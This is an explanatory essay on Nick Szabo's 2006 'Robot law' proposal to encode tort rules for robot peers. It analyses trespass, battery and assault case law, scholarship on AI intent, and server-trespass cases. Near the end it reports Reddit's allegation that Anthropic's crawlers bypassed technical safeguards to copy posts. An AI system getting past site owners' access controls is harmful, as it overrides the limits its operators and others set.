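# Encoding tort-law rules for autonomous machines acting among peers

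## What is the proposal, and which legal ideas does it use?

In 2006 Nick Szabo, an American computer scientist with a law degree, proposed that a simplified version of some tort law rules could govern robots. Sensors would detect the wrongs, and simple software would do much of the judging. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue whoever did it. *What is a Tort?* (Garton, 2025) gives as examples hitting someone on purpose, causing an accident by ignoring traffic rules, and making and selling a defective product.

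The proposal appeared on 1 November 2006 in "Robot law", a post on Szabo's blog, Unenumerated. He began with the wider question of how far anyone can mechanise law. He, the computer scientist Mark Miller and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had already argued that software can replace legal rules to some degree, especially on the internet. In "Robot law", Szabo extended the question to physical space and borrowed from the old English law of trespass, roughly what American lawyers now call the intentional torts. The post is a sketch with no program or experiment, and Szabo openly left several parts unfinished.

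### Szabo's objections to Asimov's laws

Most readers in 2006 would already have known the Laws of Robotics by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. He formulated them in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell, as Roger Clarke recounts, and first published them in the short story "Runaround". Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human or stand by while a human comes to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. Under the third, it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

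Szabo rejected Asimov's laws because they govern how servants deal with masters, and he wanted to study law among equals. The laws do not cover what one robot owes another. A robot could tear off another robot's arm without breaking any of them, as long as no human came to harm and no human had forbidden it.

Szabo's other objection was to the word "harm". He called the laws "hopelessly subjective" and also thought them computationally intractable, meaning that no practical amount of computing would let a robot apply them. He asked how a robot would determine that a human had been harmed. Even if it could, it would then face three more tasks, each harder than the one before. It would have to predict when a human was going to come to harm, work out which of its own actions would cause that harm, and find the actions that would prevent it, because Asimov's first law also forbids letting humans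 come to harm through inaction.

Szabo objected to "harm" as a rule for robots because it is subjective and intractable, but he treated these separate complaints as one. People disagree about whether an insult or a lost job counts as harm, and faster prediction would not settle that. The complaint about intractability is less secure because it depends on what machines can compute, and Szabo was judging the machines of 2006.

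Szabo added that courts have tested their rules on real disputes, while Asimov tested his laws only in fictional scenarios that Szabo considered oversimplified.

### What he asked of a replacement

Szabo set three requirements for a replacement. It should come from a real and highly evolved body of law that stresses concrete, objective rules over abstract ethical precepts. It should apply between peers. People should be able to test much of it with ordinary hardware and simple algorithms, without waiting for human-like artificial intelligence. He thought that Lego robot kits, lasers, photosensors, sonar, video cameras and some custom programming would probably be enough for a prototype.

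He had in mind the common law, which judges built up mainly by deciding individual disputes. A decision that settles a disputed point of law becomes a precedent that constrains how courts decide later cases with relevantly similar facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* uses the example of a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable even though the drinker had no contract with it. Someone who later finds glass in a jar of jam can rely on that decision if the court reads it as covering things people consume, not just bottled drinks.

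The same entry points out that most cases set no precedent. In these cases, the two sides agree on the law but disagree about who did what, when, and to whom. This is encouraging for Szabo's project, because a sensor log can help with factual disputes even if no program can interpret a precedent.

Within the common law, he chose trespass because it is defined in terms of surfaces. A trespasser on land crosses a property's boundary. Someone who commits battery touches another person's skin or clothes, or something closely attached to that person, such as a tool in the hand. People already mark many of these surfaces with fences, doors and locks, which warn visitors off and sometimes preserve evidence of forced entry.

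Szabo explained the word "trespass" as Law French for "big step". A reader corrected him in the comments, tracing it to an Old French word for passing across. Szabo defended his etymology only half-heartedly, but he kept the idea he had wanted it to support. He held that the direction and size of a movement, and whether the mover had notice of the surface, help distinguish a purposeful crossing from an accidental one.

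### The contest and the four torts

Szabo suggested a contest as one way to test the scheme. Human programmers would write the robots' software and release the robots into an arena with its own legal system. In a partly automated version, humans would referee the "police" and "courts". In the fully automated version, the programmers would withdraw once the contest began, leaving only robots and things. Only robots would be legal persons, meaning they alone would hold legal rights and duties. They could own objects, devices and regions of space, and make contracts with one another in the form of software. Szabo hoped such contests would let people try out new legal rules, and even new political systems, without hurting anyone.

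A robot that owns things and territory can suffer the same wrongs as a human owner, and Szabo chose four of them. The human versions are familiar from everyday life, although their legal names can be misleading.

Trespass to land means entering another's land, or causing something to enter it, without permission or legal authority. A walker who cuts across a neighbour's field commits trespass even if she sincerely believes the path is public. A good-faith mistake like hers is no defence under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2000. Trespass* (2025), a plain-English statement of the law for jurors. A claimant who has lost nothing can still ask for a nominal sum such as one dollar.

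Battery is an intentional and unlawful touching, such as shoving a stranger in a queue. The touch need not reach the body. In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel, Inc* (1967), the Texas Supreme Court held that snatching a plate from a man's hand in an offensive manner was a battery. H2O's introduction to the case notes that nobody had touched the man directly. The incident took place at a segregated restaurant, and the injury was to his dignity.

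In tort law, an assault is an act that makes another person expect an imminent battery. It doesn't require contact, though in everyday speech the word usually means a beating, so a fist that stops an inch from someone's nose is enough. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1301. Assault* (2025), the victim's belief must be reasonable, and words alone do not amount to an assault.

Two torts protect movable property, and Szabo grouped them under one heading. Trespass to chattels is wrongful interference with another's belongings, short of taking them over. Conversion is interference so serious that the wrongdoer must pay the belongings' full value. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2101. Trespass to Chattels* (2025) includes the example of a man who takes another's hat by mistake and returns it within two minutes of discovering the error. This is too minor to be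 conversion, but he could have owed the hat's full value if he had kept it.

For each tort, Szabo named a physical condition and the kind of sensor that might detect it. His suggested sensors included the proplet, a device for controlling property, which he had described in *Proplets* (2001).

| Tort | Condition in the robot version | Sensors | How far Szabo got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | A touch on the robot's physical surface, along a path that was probably not accidental | Touch sensors | Outlined |
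| Trespass to land | A crossing of the boundary around a space that a robot owns | Laser-break sensors around the space, or other location-finding sensors | Outlined |
| Trespass to chattels and conversion | Interference with a robot's movable property, or the taking of it | Touch sensors for trespass; radio tags, GPS or proplets for conversion | A harder problem, left "TBD" |
| Assault | A credible threat of imminent battery | Probably radar, sonar and video, with movement detection and pattern recognition | Another harder problem, details left "TBD" |

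Szabo deliberately left intent and harm out of these definitions and wanted to use deductions from physical evidence instead. If a robot forces its way across a marked boundary, the crossing itself often implies that the robot (or its programmer) meant to cross, so a court could infer intent automatically or do without it. He expected this to give the right verdict "in the vast majority of cases", but he offered no test of that claim, and the accuracy of the verdicts depends on how well the boundaries and warnings are designed.

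Applying a battery rule depends heavily on the inference. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026, a vehicle travelling at speed in Phoenix struck one of two stationary driverless taxis. Waymo, which runs the taxis, says the impact pushed that taxi into the next lane, where it hit the other. A rule based only on the second taxi's touch sensors would identify the first taxi as the wrongdoer. Szabo's version also uses the path, and a record of movement would show that the first taxi was standing still until something hit it. This case is easy to classify from trajectory evidence, but a robot that repeatedly brushes against a rival in a crowded space would be much harder.

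### Defences, evidence and human courts

Some touches and crossings are lawful. A defence is a reason that makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful. For example, a boxer can defend a punch on the ground that his opponent agreed to the fight. Szabo listed three defences for his robots: consent, self-defence and other legal authorisation, such as the authority a warrant gives a police officer.

An owner could give express consent through a smart contract describing a surface and what visitors may do inside it. Szabo (1994), in *Smart Contracts*, defined a smart contract as a computerised protocol that carries out the terms of a contract, and Szabo (1997), in *The Idea of Smart Contracts*, described the vending machine as its primitive ancestor. The proposal also suggests that entering a crowded space might imply consent to being bumped, but leaves open what else implied consent would cover among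 robots.

Calling consent a defence affects who has to prove it. In civil cases, claimants typically have to prove the elements of their claim and defendants any affirmative defence, according to Purdue Global Law School's glossary. Under California's instruction on trespass to land, the landowner must prove, among other things, that there was no permission. Szabo's list treats consent as a defence, so the intruder would have to prove permission. For a robot arena, somebody has to decide whether the owner must show from its records that no permission existed or the visitor must produce the permission it relied on.

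His plans for human law were modest, and they also concerned who must prove what. He wanted the technology to give people better notice of where the boundaries are and to gather better evidence when somebody crosses one. In the clearest cases, that evidence might establish a prima facie case, meaning the claim would succeed unless the other side answered it. He did not expect courts to apply most of these mechanical rules to people automatically.

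Nolo's *Prima Facie Definition* illustrates the term with battery. A claimant has a prima facie case if she shows that the defendant intentionally touched her in a harmful or offensive way and injured her. The defendant can still win, for example by showing that a reasonable person would not have found the touch harmful or offensive. Similarly, if a laser log in Szabo's scheme showed a delivery robot inside a fenced yard at three in the morning, the robot's owner might have to explain, but the log would not decide the case.

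Szabo also wrote of shifting the "burden of lawsuit", meaning that the apparent lawbreaker, and not the victim, would have to go to the trouble of suing. He predicted that serious lawsuits would then become very rare and legal costs would fall a great deal. Full automation was another matter. He doubted that anyone could achieve it "without at least some residual injustice". (He also thought the system might serve for prototyping "smart treaties" on weapons, an idea he mentioned in a single sentence.)

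One commenter on the Unenumerated post argued that the problem was more fundamental because law works in hindsight. Lawyers select facts from the past and arrange them into a narrative that meets a legal test, and that narrative also shapes how the people deciding the case feel about it. In the commenter's view, Szabo was using a system for describing past conduct to prescribe future conduct. The objection has some force against automatic verdicts but much less against notice and evidence, since a fence already shows people in advance where they may not walk, and lawyers can use a record of a crossing in a narrative like any other fact. Szabo later made a related distinction in a talk that IBTimes UK covered in *Nick Szabo says smart contracts substitute an army of lawyers and accountants*. He said that law, or "wet code", works by analogy in human minds and is flexible, whereas software,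 or "dry code", is rigid.

### The assumption about incentives

Rules of this kind deter only if breaking them carries a penalty. Szabo therefore made what he called his main anthropomorphic assumption, that the threat of losing property, or of damage or destruction, can motivate a robot. He suggested that readers who found this unrealistic think of the robots as agents of humans who are no longer present. The contest rules would impose monetary penalties on the owners, so the programmers would have a reason to write software that avoids both penalties and damage. An observer could then treat the robots as if they responded to incentives themselves, within what Szabo called the "limits of flexibility and forethought" of simple algorithms.

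The fallback is easier to believe than the original assumption, but it moves deterrence outside the contest. A programmer can respond to a penalty when writing the code beforehand or revising it for the next contest. During the contest, there is no response unless the software is already written to take the penalty for a violation into account. The fallback also fits poorly with the idea of a society of equal machines, because the robots own the property inside the arena while the humans outside it pay the fines. Szabo left the question of who would punish a robot, and by what authority, to a later post he hoped to write.

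## How objective are the real rules of trespass, battery and assault?

Szabo chose trespass because he thought its rules were concrete and objective. For a robot, a rule is objective if somebody can apply it from observable facts, without knowing what anyone was thinking. His premise can be checked for American law against the Restatements of Torts. In these, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, sets out the rules it finds in court decisions. Courts don't have to follow a Restatement, but many adopt its wording.

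The drafters of the newest volume partly agree with Szabo about battery and assault, whose rules he hoped to try out on Lego robots. In The ALI Adviser's *Torts*, they describe these torts as "more rule-like and more precise" than negligence, where courts often apply flexible standards of reasonableness. They also admit to important disagreements about what the older wording means. Work began in 2012, and the volume went through more than 20 drafts, according to the American Law Institute's *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026).

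A rule can also be precise without being objective, because it can precisely define a required state of mind. One way to test the premise is to split each tort into its elements and ask whether a court decides each one from a physical fact, an inference about somebody's mind, or a social convention about how people treat one another.

### Trespass to land

A landowner suing for trespass has to show that the defendant intentionally entered the land, but needn't show any damage. (For trespass to chattels, American courts generally require proof of some harm.) The entry is a physical fact. The boundary comes from deeds and surveys, but people usually settle and record it before any dispute, so a robot can store it as coordinates.

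Trespass to land requires very little intent, so the word "intended" is less of a problem than it looks for a scheme that leaves minds out. Under the usual test, which Simons and Cardi (2018) explain in *Restating the Intentional Torts to Persons*, a defendant intends a result if he acts for the purpose of causing it or knows with substantial certainty that it will follow. In trespass to land, the result is the entry, so someone who wrongly believes that she is on a public path still intends to be where she is. Simons and Cardi, who led the drafting of the new volume, accept that this intention is less culpable than the kind that battery requires.

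English judges took this view early. In *Basely v Clarkson* (1681), a man mowing his own strip of land cut some of his neighbour's grass by mistake. He lost because he had mowed voluntarily. The judges refused to try what he had intended or known, reasoning that nobody could know this, which is remarkably close to Szabo's reasoning. American courts have applied the rule to children. In *Briese v. Maechtle* (1911), the Wisconsin Supreme Court recalled that it had once held a child liable for trespass on land, though the child had acted without malice. AALS's *Student Doctrinal Outline at End of Battery* (2021) gives a parallel from outside land law, in which a hunter shot a dog he took for a wolf and his good-faith mistake did not cancel his intent.

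The mental element requires only that the defendant's movement was his own. A man whom others carry over a fence does not intend to enter. For a robot, a log of its motor commands would usually show whether it moved itself, just as a record of movement would clear the stationary taxi in Phoenix.

Szabo's definition of trespass is harder to encode than the law he borrowed. In the Unenumerated post, he describes a trespass as a crossing that the trespasser knew, or should have known, was unlawful, given the notice and the physical cues at the boundary. Courts don't require this for trespass to land. "Should have known" is a standard, so somebody has to decide how much notice is enough. Without those words, a robot would be liable for entering a yard that its out-of-date map showed as public, which is harsh, but no harsher than the rule for people.

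### Battery

The contact in a battery is also a physical fact, and it can be very slight. In Cole v Turner (1704), Chief Justice Holt held that the least touching of another person in anger was a battery. The words "in anger" make a state of mind part of the definition. Holt also held that if two people met in a narrow passage and one touched the other gently, without violence or intent to harm, it was no battery, but it was if he forced his way through rudely.

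Modern English judges have replaced the requirement of anger with a social convention. In Collins v Wilcock (1984), a police officer took hold of a woman without any power to detain her. Lord Justice Robert Goff started from the rule that any touching of another person, however slight, may be a battery, then made an exception for all contact that is "generally acceptable in the ordinary conduct of daily life".

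His examples, which the High Court of Justice's *Kevin Marland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2023) quotes at length, show that the exception involves fine distinctions. Nobody can complain of the inevitable jostling in a supermarket or an underground station. A person may lawfully tap someone on the shoulder to get their attention, but not restrain them. Repeated tapping after they have obviously ignored it may become a battery, although someone who is lost or distressed may be allowed a second touch. Goff said the answer depends on the facts of each case.

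A touch sensor could apply the broad rule. But nearly all everyday touching falls under the exception, so whether contact is lawful usually depends on the exception, which the sensor can't apply.

In Marland, the High Court upheld the conviction of a man who had grabbed his drunken partner by both shoulders to take her to his car. He said he was concerned for her safety, but he knew that she did not want to go. His lawyer relied on McMillan v Crown Prosecution Service (2008), in which a police officer had lawfully taken a drunken woman's arm to steady her on steep steps. Pressure sensors might have recorded much the same grip in both cases, but the judge distinguished them partly because the officer had not acted against the woman's will. Both are criminal cases, and not every detail carries over to tort. In particular, a defendant who honestly but mistakenly believes that the other person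 consents is not guilty of the crime, even if his belief is unreasonable.

American courts ask whether a contact was harmful or offensive. Harm is mostly physical, such as a broken bone, but offence is not. The American Law Institute's *§ 103. Battery* (2015), an early draft of part of the new volume, defines an offensive contact mainly as one that offends "a reasonable sense of personal dignity". It ordinarily leaves the decision to a jury, which applies its view of current social norms to facts such as the parties' relationship, the place, the force and the motive. In one of its examples, a lawyer is rude but does not commit a battery by gently pushing a door against a paralegal to keep him out of a private conversation.

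These norms also change. In 1979 a North Carolina court rejected an employee's claim against a supervisor who had smoked cigars in his own office with the employee present, even though he knew the employee was allergic to tobacco smoke. The drafters thought the employee would very likely win today.

They had more trouble with unusually sensitive victims, and disagreed about whether liability should depend on what the actor knew or on his purpose. Under the 2015 wording, a person who puts a harmless butterfly on a colleague's neck, knowing that she is terrified of butterflies, can be liable. The members of the Institute approved that rule by a very close vote, and many of them preferred to ask whether the person's purpose was to offend. A later draft, the American Law Institute's *Intentional Torts to Persons* (2020), which the members had not yet considered, replaced the knowledge test with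 one based on the actor's "primary purpose".

Robots have no dignity to offend, so a contest could drop the offensive-contact branch of battery. It would still need a rule about jostling, because robots that share a floor will bump into one another.

One way to supply that rule is to make it depend on the setting. Wisconsin judges did this in 1891, in a case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Vosburg v. Putney*. On 20 February 1889, an eleven-year-old boy kicked a fourteen-year-old just below the knee, across the aisle of a classroom. The leg became badly inflamed. A jury found that the younger boy had meant no harm but awarded $2,500 against him. On appeal, the court held that the victim did not have to prove an intention to harm, because if the kick was unlawful, so was the intention to kick.

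The judges considered the kick unlawful because the teacher had already called the class to order. If the boys had been playing ordinary games on the playground, they would have hesitated to say the same, because of what they called the "implied license of the playgrounds". Twenty years later, in *Briese v. Maechtle*, the same court treated a schoolboy who had injured another during play in the school yard as doing a strictly lawful act. (The Vosburg court did order a new trial, but only because a doctor had given his opinion on the cause of the injury without being asked to consider an earlier wound near the same knee.)

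A programmer could encode part of this by marking zones and hours in which contact is allowed. The rest is harder because the judges limited the playground licence to the usual sports, played without malice, wantonness or negligence. A program would still have to recognise a usual game and tell rough play from spite.

*Garratt v. Dailey* (1955) is the best-known American case on intent. In July 1951 Brian Dailey, aged five, moved a chair in Ruth Garratt's back yard. She went to sit where it had been, fell, and broke her hip. The trial judge accepted the boy's story that he had moved the chair to sit in it himself, noticed that she was about to sit down, and tried to get it back under her. The Supreme Court of Washington held that he had committed a battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he didn't want to hurt her or play a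 prank. If he realised only that there was a very grave risk of her falling, he might be negligent or reckless, but that would not amount to intent.

The court sent the case back for a finding on what Brian knew and indicated how physical evidence could help. If Garratt had proved that Brian moved the chair as she was sitting down, his intent would have been plain. The trial judge reviewed the sequence of events again, found that she had already begun to sit when Brian took the chair, and concluded that he knew. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment against him in 1956.

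This case is good evidence for Szabo, since a court inferred a child's knowledge from the timing of two movements. It also exposes a gap in his battery rule. Garratt hit the ground without Brian ever touching her, so a robot in her position would register contact with the ground rather than with him. The law also sets no percentage for "substantial certainty", so anyone who encoded the test would have to pick one.

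### Assault

Assault depends on the victim's mind as well as the defendant's. In Collins v Wilcock, quoted in Turner's English textbook *Unlocking Torts*, Goff defined assault as an act that causes another person to "apprehend the infliction of immediate, unlawful, force". To apprehend a blow is to expect it, and a brave person can expect one without being afraid. Someone who is asleep when a punch misses him expects nothing and has no claim for assault.

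Lawyers disagree about whether the expectation of contact has to be reasonable. California's jury instructions require it, and Turner's preferred definition includes the word "reasonably". The American Law Institute's drafters took the opposite view in 2015, writing that an actor who causes a real anticipation of contact can be liable even if a reasonable person would not have anticipated any.

A robot's closest equivalent to apprehension is probably a collision warning from its own software. Under the drafters' rule, an owner could win more claims by setting that software to give warnings more readily. California's rule would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide how a reasonable robot predicts collisions.

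The contact must also be imminent. In Stephens v Myers (1830), a man at a parish meeting advanced on the chairman with a clenched fist, and a churchwarden stopped him before he came within reach. Chief Justice Tindal told the jury that this was an assault if the man would have reached the chairman within a second or two. In the second Restatement, "imminent" similarly means without significant delay. An algorithm could handle imminence better than any other element of assault, because it can estimate the time to contact from distance and closing speed. A contest could also set a cut-off in seconds, which the cases don't do.

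Assault also depends on the defendant's intent. The judges in Vosburg accepted that a claim for assault alone, without a touch, required an intention to do harm. The modern American test applies the one from Garratt to either a contact or the expectation of one. The defendant must have the purpose of causing one of them, or know that one of them is substantially certain.

Szabo's version, a "credible threat of imminent battery", changes the tort more than he acknowledged, because it replaces the victim's expectation with the credibility of the threat. A swing from behind that misses is not an assault in law, because the victim never saw it coming, but it could be one under Szabo's rule. If a man points an unloaded gun at someone who thinks it is loaded, the victim expects to be shot, but Szabo did not say whether to judge the threat's credibility by the victim's information or by the true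 state of the gun.

The table sets out the elements of all three torts, without the defences.

| Tort | Element | Mainly turns on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trespass to land | Entry | Physical fact, once a deed or survey fixes the boundary | Stepping off a public path |
| Trespass to land | Intent to enter | Inference about the mind, but a very limited one | Mowing a neighbour's grass by mistake |
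| Battery | Contact | Physical fact | A hand on a shoulder |
| Battery | Intent to cause contact | Inference about the mind | Moving a chair as someone sits down |
| Battery | Harm | Physical fact | A broken hip |
| Battery | Offence, or contact beyond what daily life allows | Social convention | A kick in class compared with one in a playground game |
| Assault | The victim's expectation of contact | Inference about the victim's mind | A punch that misses a sleeper |
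| Assault | Reasonableness of that expectation, where courts require it | Social convention | A victim who flinches at everything |
| Assault | Imminence | Mostly physical fact | A fist that is a second or two away |
| Assault | Intent to cause contact or the expectation of it | Inference about the mind | Advancing on a chairman to strike him |

Szabo's premise is therefore close to true for trespass to land, which requires no damage and only a slight mental element, but much less so for battery and assault. Harm, which he rejected as subjective, is one of the more physical elements of battery, at least when it means bodily injury. The social conventions cause more difficulty, and he mentioned them only in passing, in his example of bumping in a crowded space.

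### Ascribing intent to machines

Like Szabo, Ayres and Balkin (2024) want to judge machines without inquiring into mental states. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, they start from a possible loophole. Many rules make liability depend on intent. AI programs, or at least those of 2024, do not have intentions as humans do, so a company might escape liability by giving a job to a program instead of a person.

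Courts already deal with defendants whose minds they cannot read, and with corporations, which have no single mind. According to Ayres and Balkin, a court can ascribe an intention to the defendant whatever he was really thinking, or it can compare his conduct with an external standard, usually that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires knowledge, recklessness or purpose from a human, the people who design, maintain and use the program would have to meet a standard of reasonableness instead. If the rule for humans is already stricter than that, it would still apply.

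Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes considers a person's actual state of mind. In Counterman v. Colorado, the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that he understood that they were threatening. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear of misjudging what counts as a threat. They argue that this reason doesn't apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. One could object that software companies fear liability and may block lawful output. This objection is serious for speech, but less so for robots that hit people.

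Both proposals use the word "objective", but in different senses. Szabo wanted rules that a machine could apply from sensor data. Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonableness is objective only in that it does not depend on the defendant's state of mind, and a judge or jury still has to decide what was reasonable. A court could use their argument to decide whom to hold responsible when a robot knocks someone over, but an automatic referee would have nothing to compute. They also want people and companies to be liable, whereas the robots in Szabo's contest would be the only legal persons.

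To support their presumption of intent, Ayres and Balkin claim that courts presume people intend the injuries they cause, and they cite a passage from the second Restatement. But that passage is about someone who acts knowing that a result is certain or substantially certain. Garratt used the same test, and the court said that even a very grave risk was not enough. A foreseeable result can be far less likely than that. The operator of a thousand delivery robots can foresee that one of them will bump into a pedestrian this month, and under the presumption the robot would have intended the bump. The presumption may be defensible as a proposal for reform, but it would turn many accidents into intentional torts. Ayres and Balkin work out their proposal for defamation and copyright, so they do not have to deal with the jostling cases.

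Szabo's inference fails at a different point, when it is applied to battery. A forced crossing is good evidence that the mover meant to cross, and for trespass to land that is almost all a court needs. For battery, proof that someone meant to make contact is often not enough. The officer who steadied the woman on the steps meant to take her arm, and anyone who taps a stranger on the shoulder means to touch them. A perfect detector of purposeful contact would still report both as batteries, because it has no information about which purposeful contacts people accept.

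Inferring a robot's aim from its actions may also be less reliable than inferring a person's. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) cites 2023 research in which language models behaved differently when given the same prompt again or a paraphrase of it. If a robot runs on a model like that, one shove is weaker evidence of a lasting aim than it would be for a person. But investigators can sometimes rerun the software in the same situation many times and count how often it shoves, which they can't do with a person.

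Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to treat AI conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and developed strategies, and they propose a list of factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat such conduct as intentional, without making the AI a legal person. If they are right, the premise that AI has no intentions is less secure than Ayres and Balkin assumed, although applying the factors takes as much judgement as applying the test for human intent.

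Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would rather prevent wrongs than interpret them afterwards. Writing about software agents that shop and post online, they treat the law governing human agents as a specification of harms to avoid and look for technical controls, such as the interfaces through which an agent has to make its requests. The physical equivalent for land would be a robot that cannot drive past stored coordinates without a valid permission. A similar control for jostling would require a list of the touches that are acceptable in a crowd. Goff gave examples but otherwise left what is acceptable to the facts of each case.

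## How have courts applied trespass to software and robots?

Trespass to land suits Szabo's scheme because a landowner doesn't have to prove damage. But when software began accessing other people's computers without permission, American judges instead applied trespass to chattels, which covers movable property such as servers. Under that rule, the owner normally has to show harm, which is the element Szabo wanted to leave out.

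### The harm requirement

Lastowka's *Decoding Cyberproperty* gives the example of someone who brushes against a car although its owner has forbidden it. This is rude, but it isn't a trespass to chattels, because the car is undamaged and the owner still has it. The owner may try to keep people away from the car, but the state won't get involved if that fails.

In *Glidden v. Szybiak* (1949), the New Hampshire Supreme Court applied the rule to a dog that bit a child after she pulled its ears. The dog's owners argued that she had been committing a tort at the time, which would have freed them from liability. The court rejected this because nobody claimed that she had injured the dog. Lastowka argues that hearing disputes about every defiantly touched dog or umbrella would burden society more than it benefited it. He also points out an odd exception in the second Restatement for using someone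 else's toothbrush, which most people would consider spoiled even though it may be as good as new.

Szabo suggested touch sensors for this tort. They would report both Elaine and the person who brushed against the car, so a rule based on touch alone would be much stricter than the law.

Lastowka traces the online cases to *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), in which two teenage brothers tried to get free long-distance calls by guessing access codes. They made 162 calls by hand over several days without success, then used a computer to make about 1,300 in seven hours, which tied up the small company's switching network and kept paying customers from using it. A California appeals court held that this was a trespass to chattels. But it rejected an award of nearly $50,000 because the trial court had based it on the company's flat daily charge for unauthorised access, and it told the company to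 prove its actual losses. Automation made the difference, since the 162 manual calls would hardly have disrupted the network.

### From CompuServe to Hamidi

In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), an internet provider sued a company that was sending its subscribers unsolicited bulk email advertising. CompuServe had told the company to stop and had installed filters, which the advertiser evaded by falsifying the messages' origin. Although no machine broke down, the federal judge in Ohio accepted that the messages used disk space and processing power that CompuServe needed for its subscribers, which made the equipment less valuable to it. He also counted subscribers' complaints and departures as harm. He granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is continuing.

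*eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) concerned a web crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies information from them. Bidder's Edge used one to gather listings from several auction sites so that shoppers could compare them. After talks about a licence failed, eBay demanded that Bidder's Edge stop and blocked many of the internet addresses the crawler was using. Bidder's Edge continued through intermediary computers that hid where its requests came from.

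The evidence of harm was weaker than in CompuServe. By eBay's count, the crawler made about 100,000 requests a day, at most about 1.5% of eBay's total. The judge granted a preliminary injunction without finding that the site had slowed down. He reasoned that Bidder's Edge was using eBay's capacity, however little, and that if he allowed it, other companies would probably send crawlers too, until eBay's customers could no longer get through.

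The California Supreme Court took a narrower view of harm in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six mass emails over nearly two years criticising the company's employment practices. A single mailing could go to as many as 35,000 addresses (Hylton 2007, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Immunity*). Hamidi refused Intel's written demand to stop, but he removed recipients who asked. His messages did not damage or slow Intel's computers, so Intel based its claim of harm on the time its employees spent reading them and its technical staff spent trying to block them.

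Intel won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed, four to three. It held that Intel had to show that the emails had impaired the working of its computers or threatened to. The time employees spent reading was not an injury to the computers, and the majority thought it circular to treat the cost of preventing an injury as the injury. It distinguished earlier cases in which the volume of traffic had burdened the owner's system, or would have if others had joined in. In dissent, Justice Janice Rogers Brown argued that any unauthorised use of a chattel should be enough.

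All three defendants in these cases knew that they were unwelcome. Szabo's proposed rules, published three years after the Hamidi decision, depend on whether someone knowingly crossed a marked boundary, so Hamidi would probably have been liable under a version for servers. He was not liable under California law because he had not caused the kind of harm that the tort requires.

The harm in these cases is also easier to measure than the harm in Asimov's first law, because a server's operator can log processor load, disk use and response times. A simple program could report any visitor who takes more than a fixed share of capacity or delays other users by more than a fixed time. Someone would have to choose those limits, because the judges set none. The eBay judge's worry about imitators would be harder to encode, because it concerned future traffic. Still, for computers, Szabo could have kept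 both a harm requirement and his preference for sensors and simple algorithms.

### Should the law protect servers like land?

Some legal scholars wanted to give server owners roughly the protection that landowners have. In *Defending Cyberproperty* (2004), Bellia proposed a qualified version that would let owners exclude unwanted uses of their systems if they had given actual notice of what they allowed or had set up the system so that the restriction was plain. A website's general terms would not necessarily be enough if the visitor had never seen them.

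Her main argument was that owners with too little legal protection would rely more on technical barriers, which can exclude people just as completely but lack the law's flexibility and common-sense exceptions. For example, a judge can let through a researcher whom a filter would block for matching its pattern. She accepted that courts should sometimes limit an owner's power to exclude, such as when the owner mainly wanted to suppress competition.

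Lastowka, who had been one of Hamidi's lawyers, disagreed with the comparison to land. He thought that stopping other machines from interacting with a networked computer is not much like keeping people off a field. He also challenged the claim, associated with Lawrence Lessig, that software code is a kind of law. Being technically able to shut people out does not show that the law should support doing so. This objection also applies to Szabo, who started from the idea that software can replace some legal rules.

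Hylton's answer depends on whether a resource is private or public. He used Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's 1972 distinction between property rules and liability rules. A property rule requires the visitor to get permission first, and a court can stop anyone who doesn't. Under a liability rule, the visitor needs no permission but has to pay for any damage. Calabresi and Melamed favoured property rules where the parties can bargain easily and liability rules where they can't, as with two drivers who are strangers until they crash. Hylton concluded that trespass should cover breaking a code to reach private information, but not sending spam to a public email system. On that view, the CompuServe judge was wrong to use trespass, even though the harm was much clearer than in Hamidi.

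Calabresi and Melamed's test suits machine peers quite well. A robot at the edge of another robot's marked zone can ask permission by radio with almost no effort, so a property rule makes sense. Two robots that meet at speed in a corridor have no time to negotiate, and a rule requiring permission for every bump would stop them from moving.

### Reddit, Amazon and the AI companies

These arguments returned when AI companies began using crawlers to collect training data and, later, software agents to carry out tasks for users. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in a San Francisco state court, alleging that Anthropic had used bots to copy Reddit users' posts for training. Reddit's five claims include trespass to chattels, breach of contract and unfair competition. Anthropic said it disagreed and would defend itself "vigorously", Fortune (2025) reported.

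Most of the argument so far has been about copyright. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit was really complaining about copying, which federal copyright law governs. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back in March 2026, describing the claims as arising partly from "technical trespass and server impairment". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), she held that the trespass claim involved more than a copyright claim because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards.

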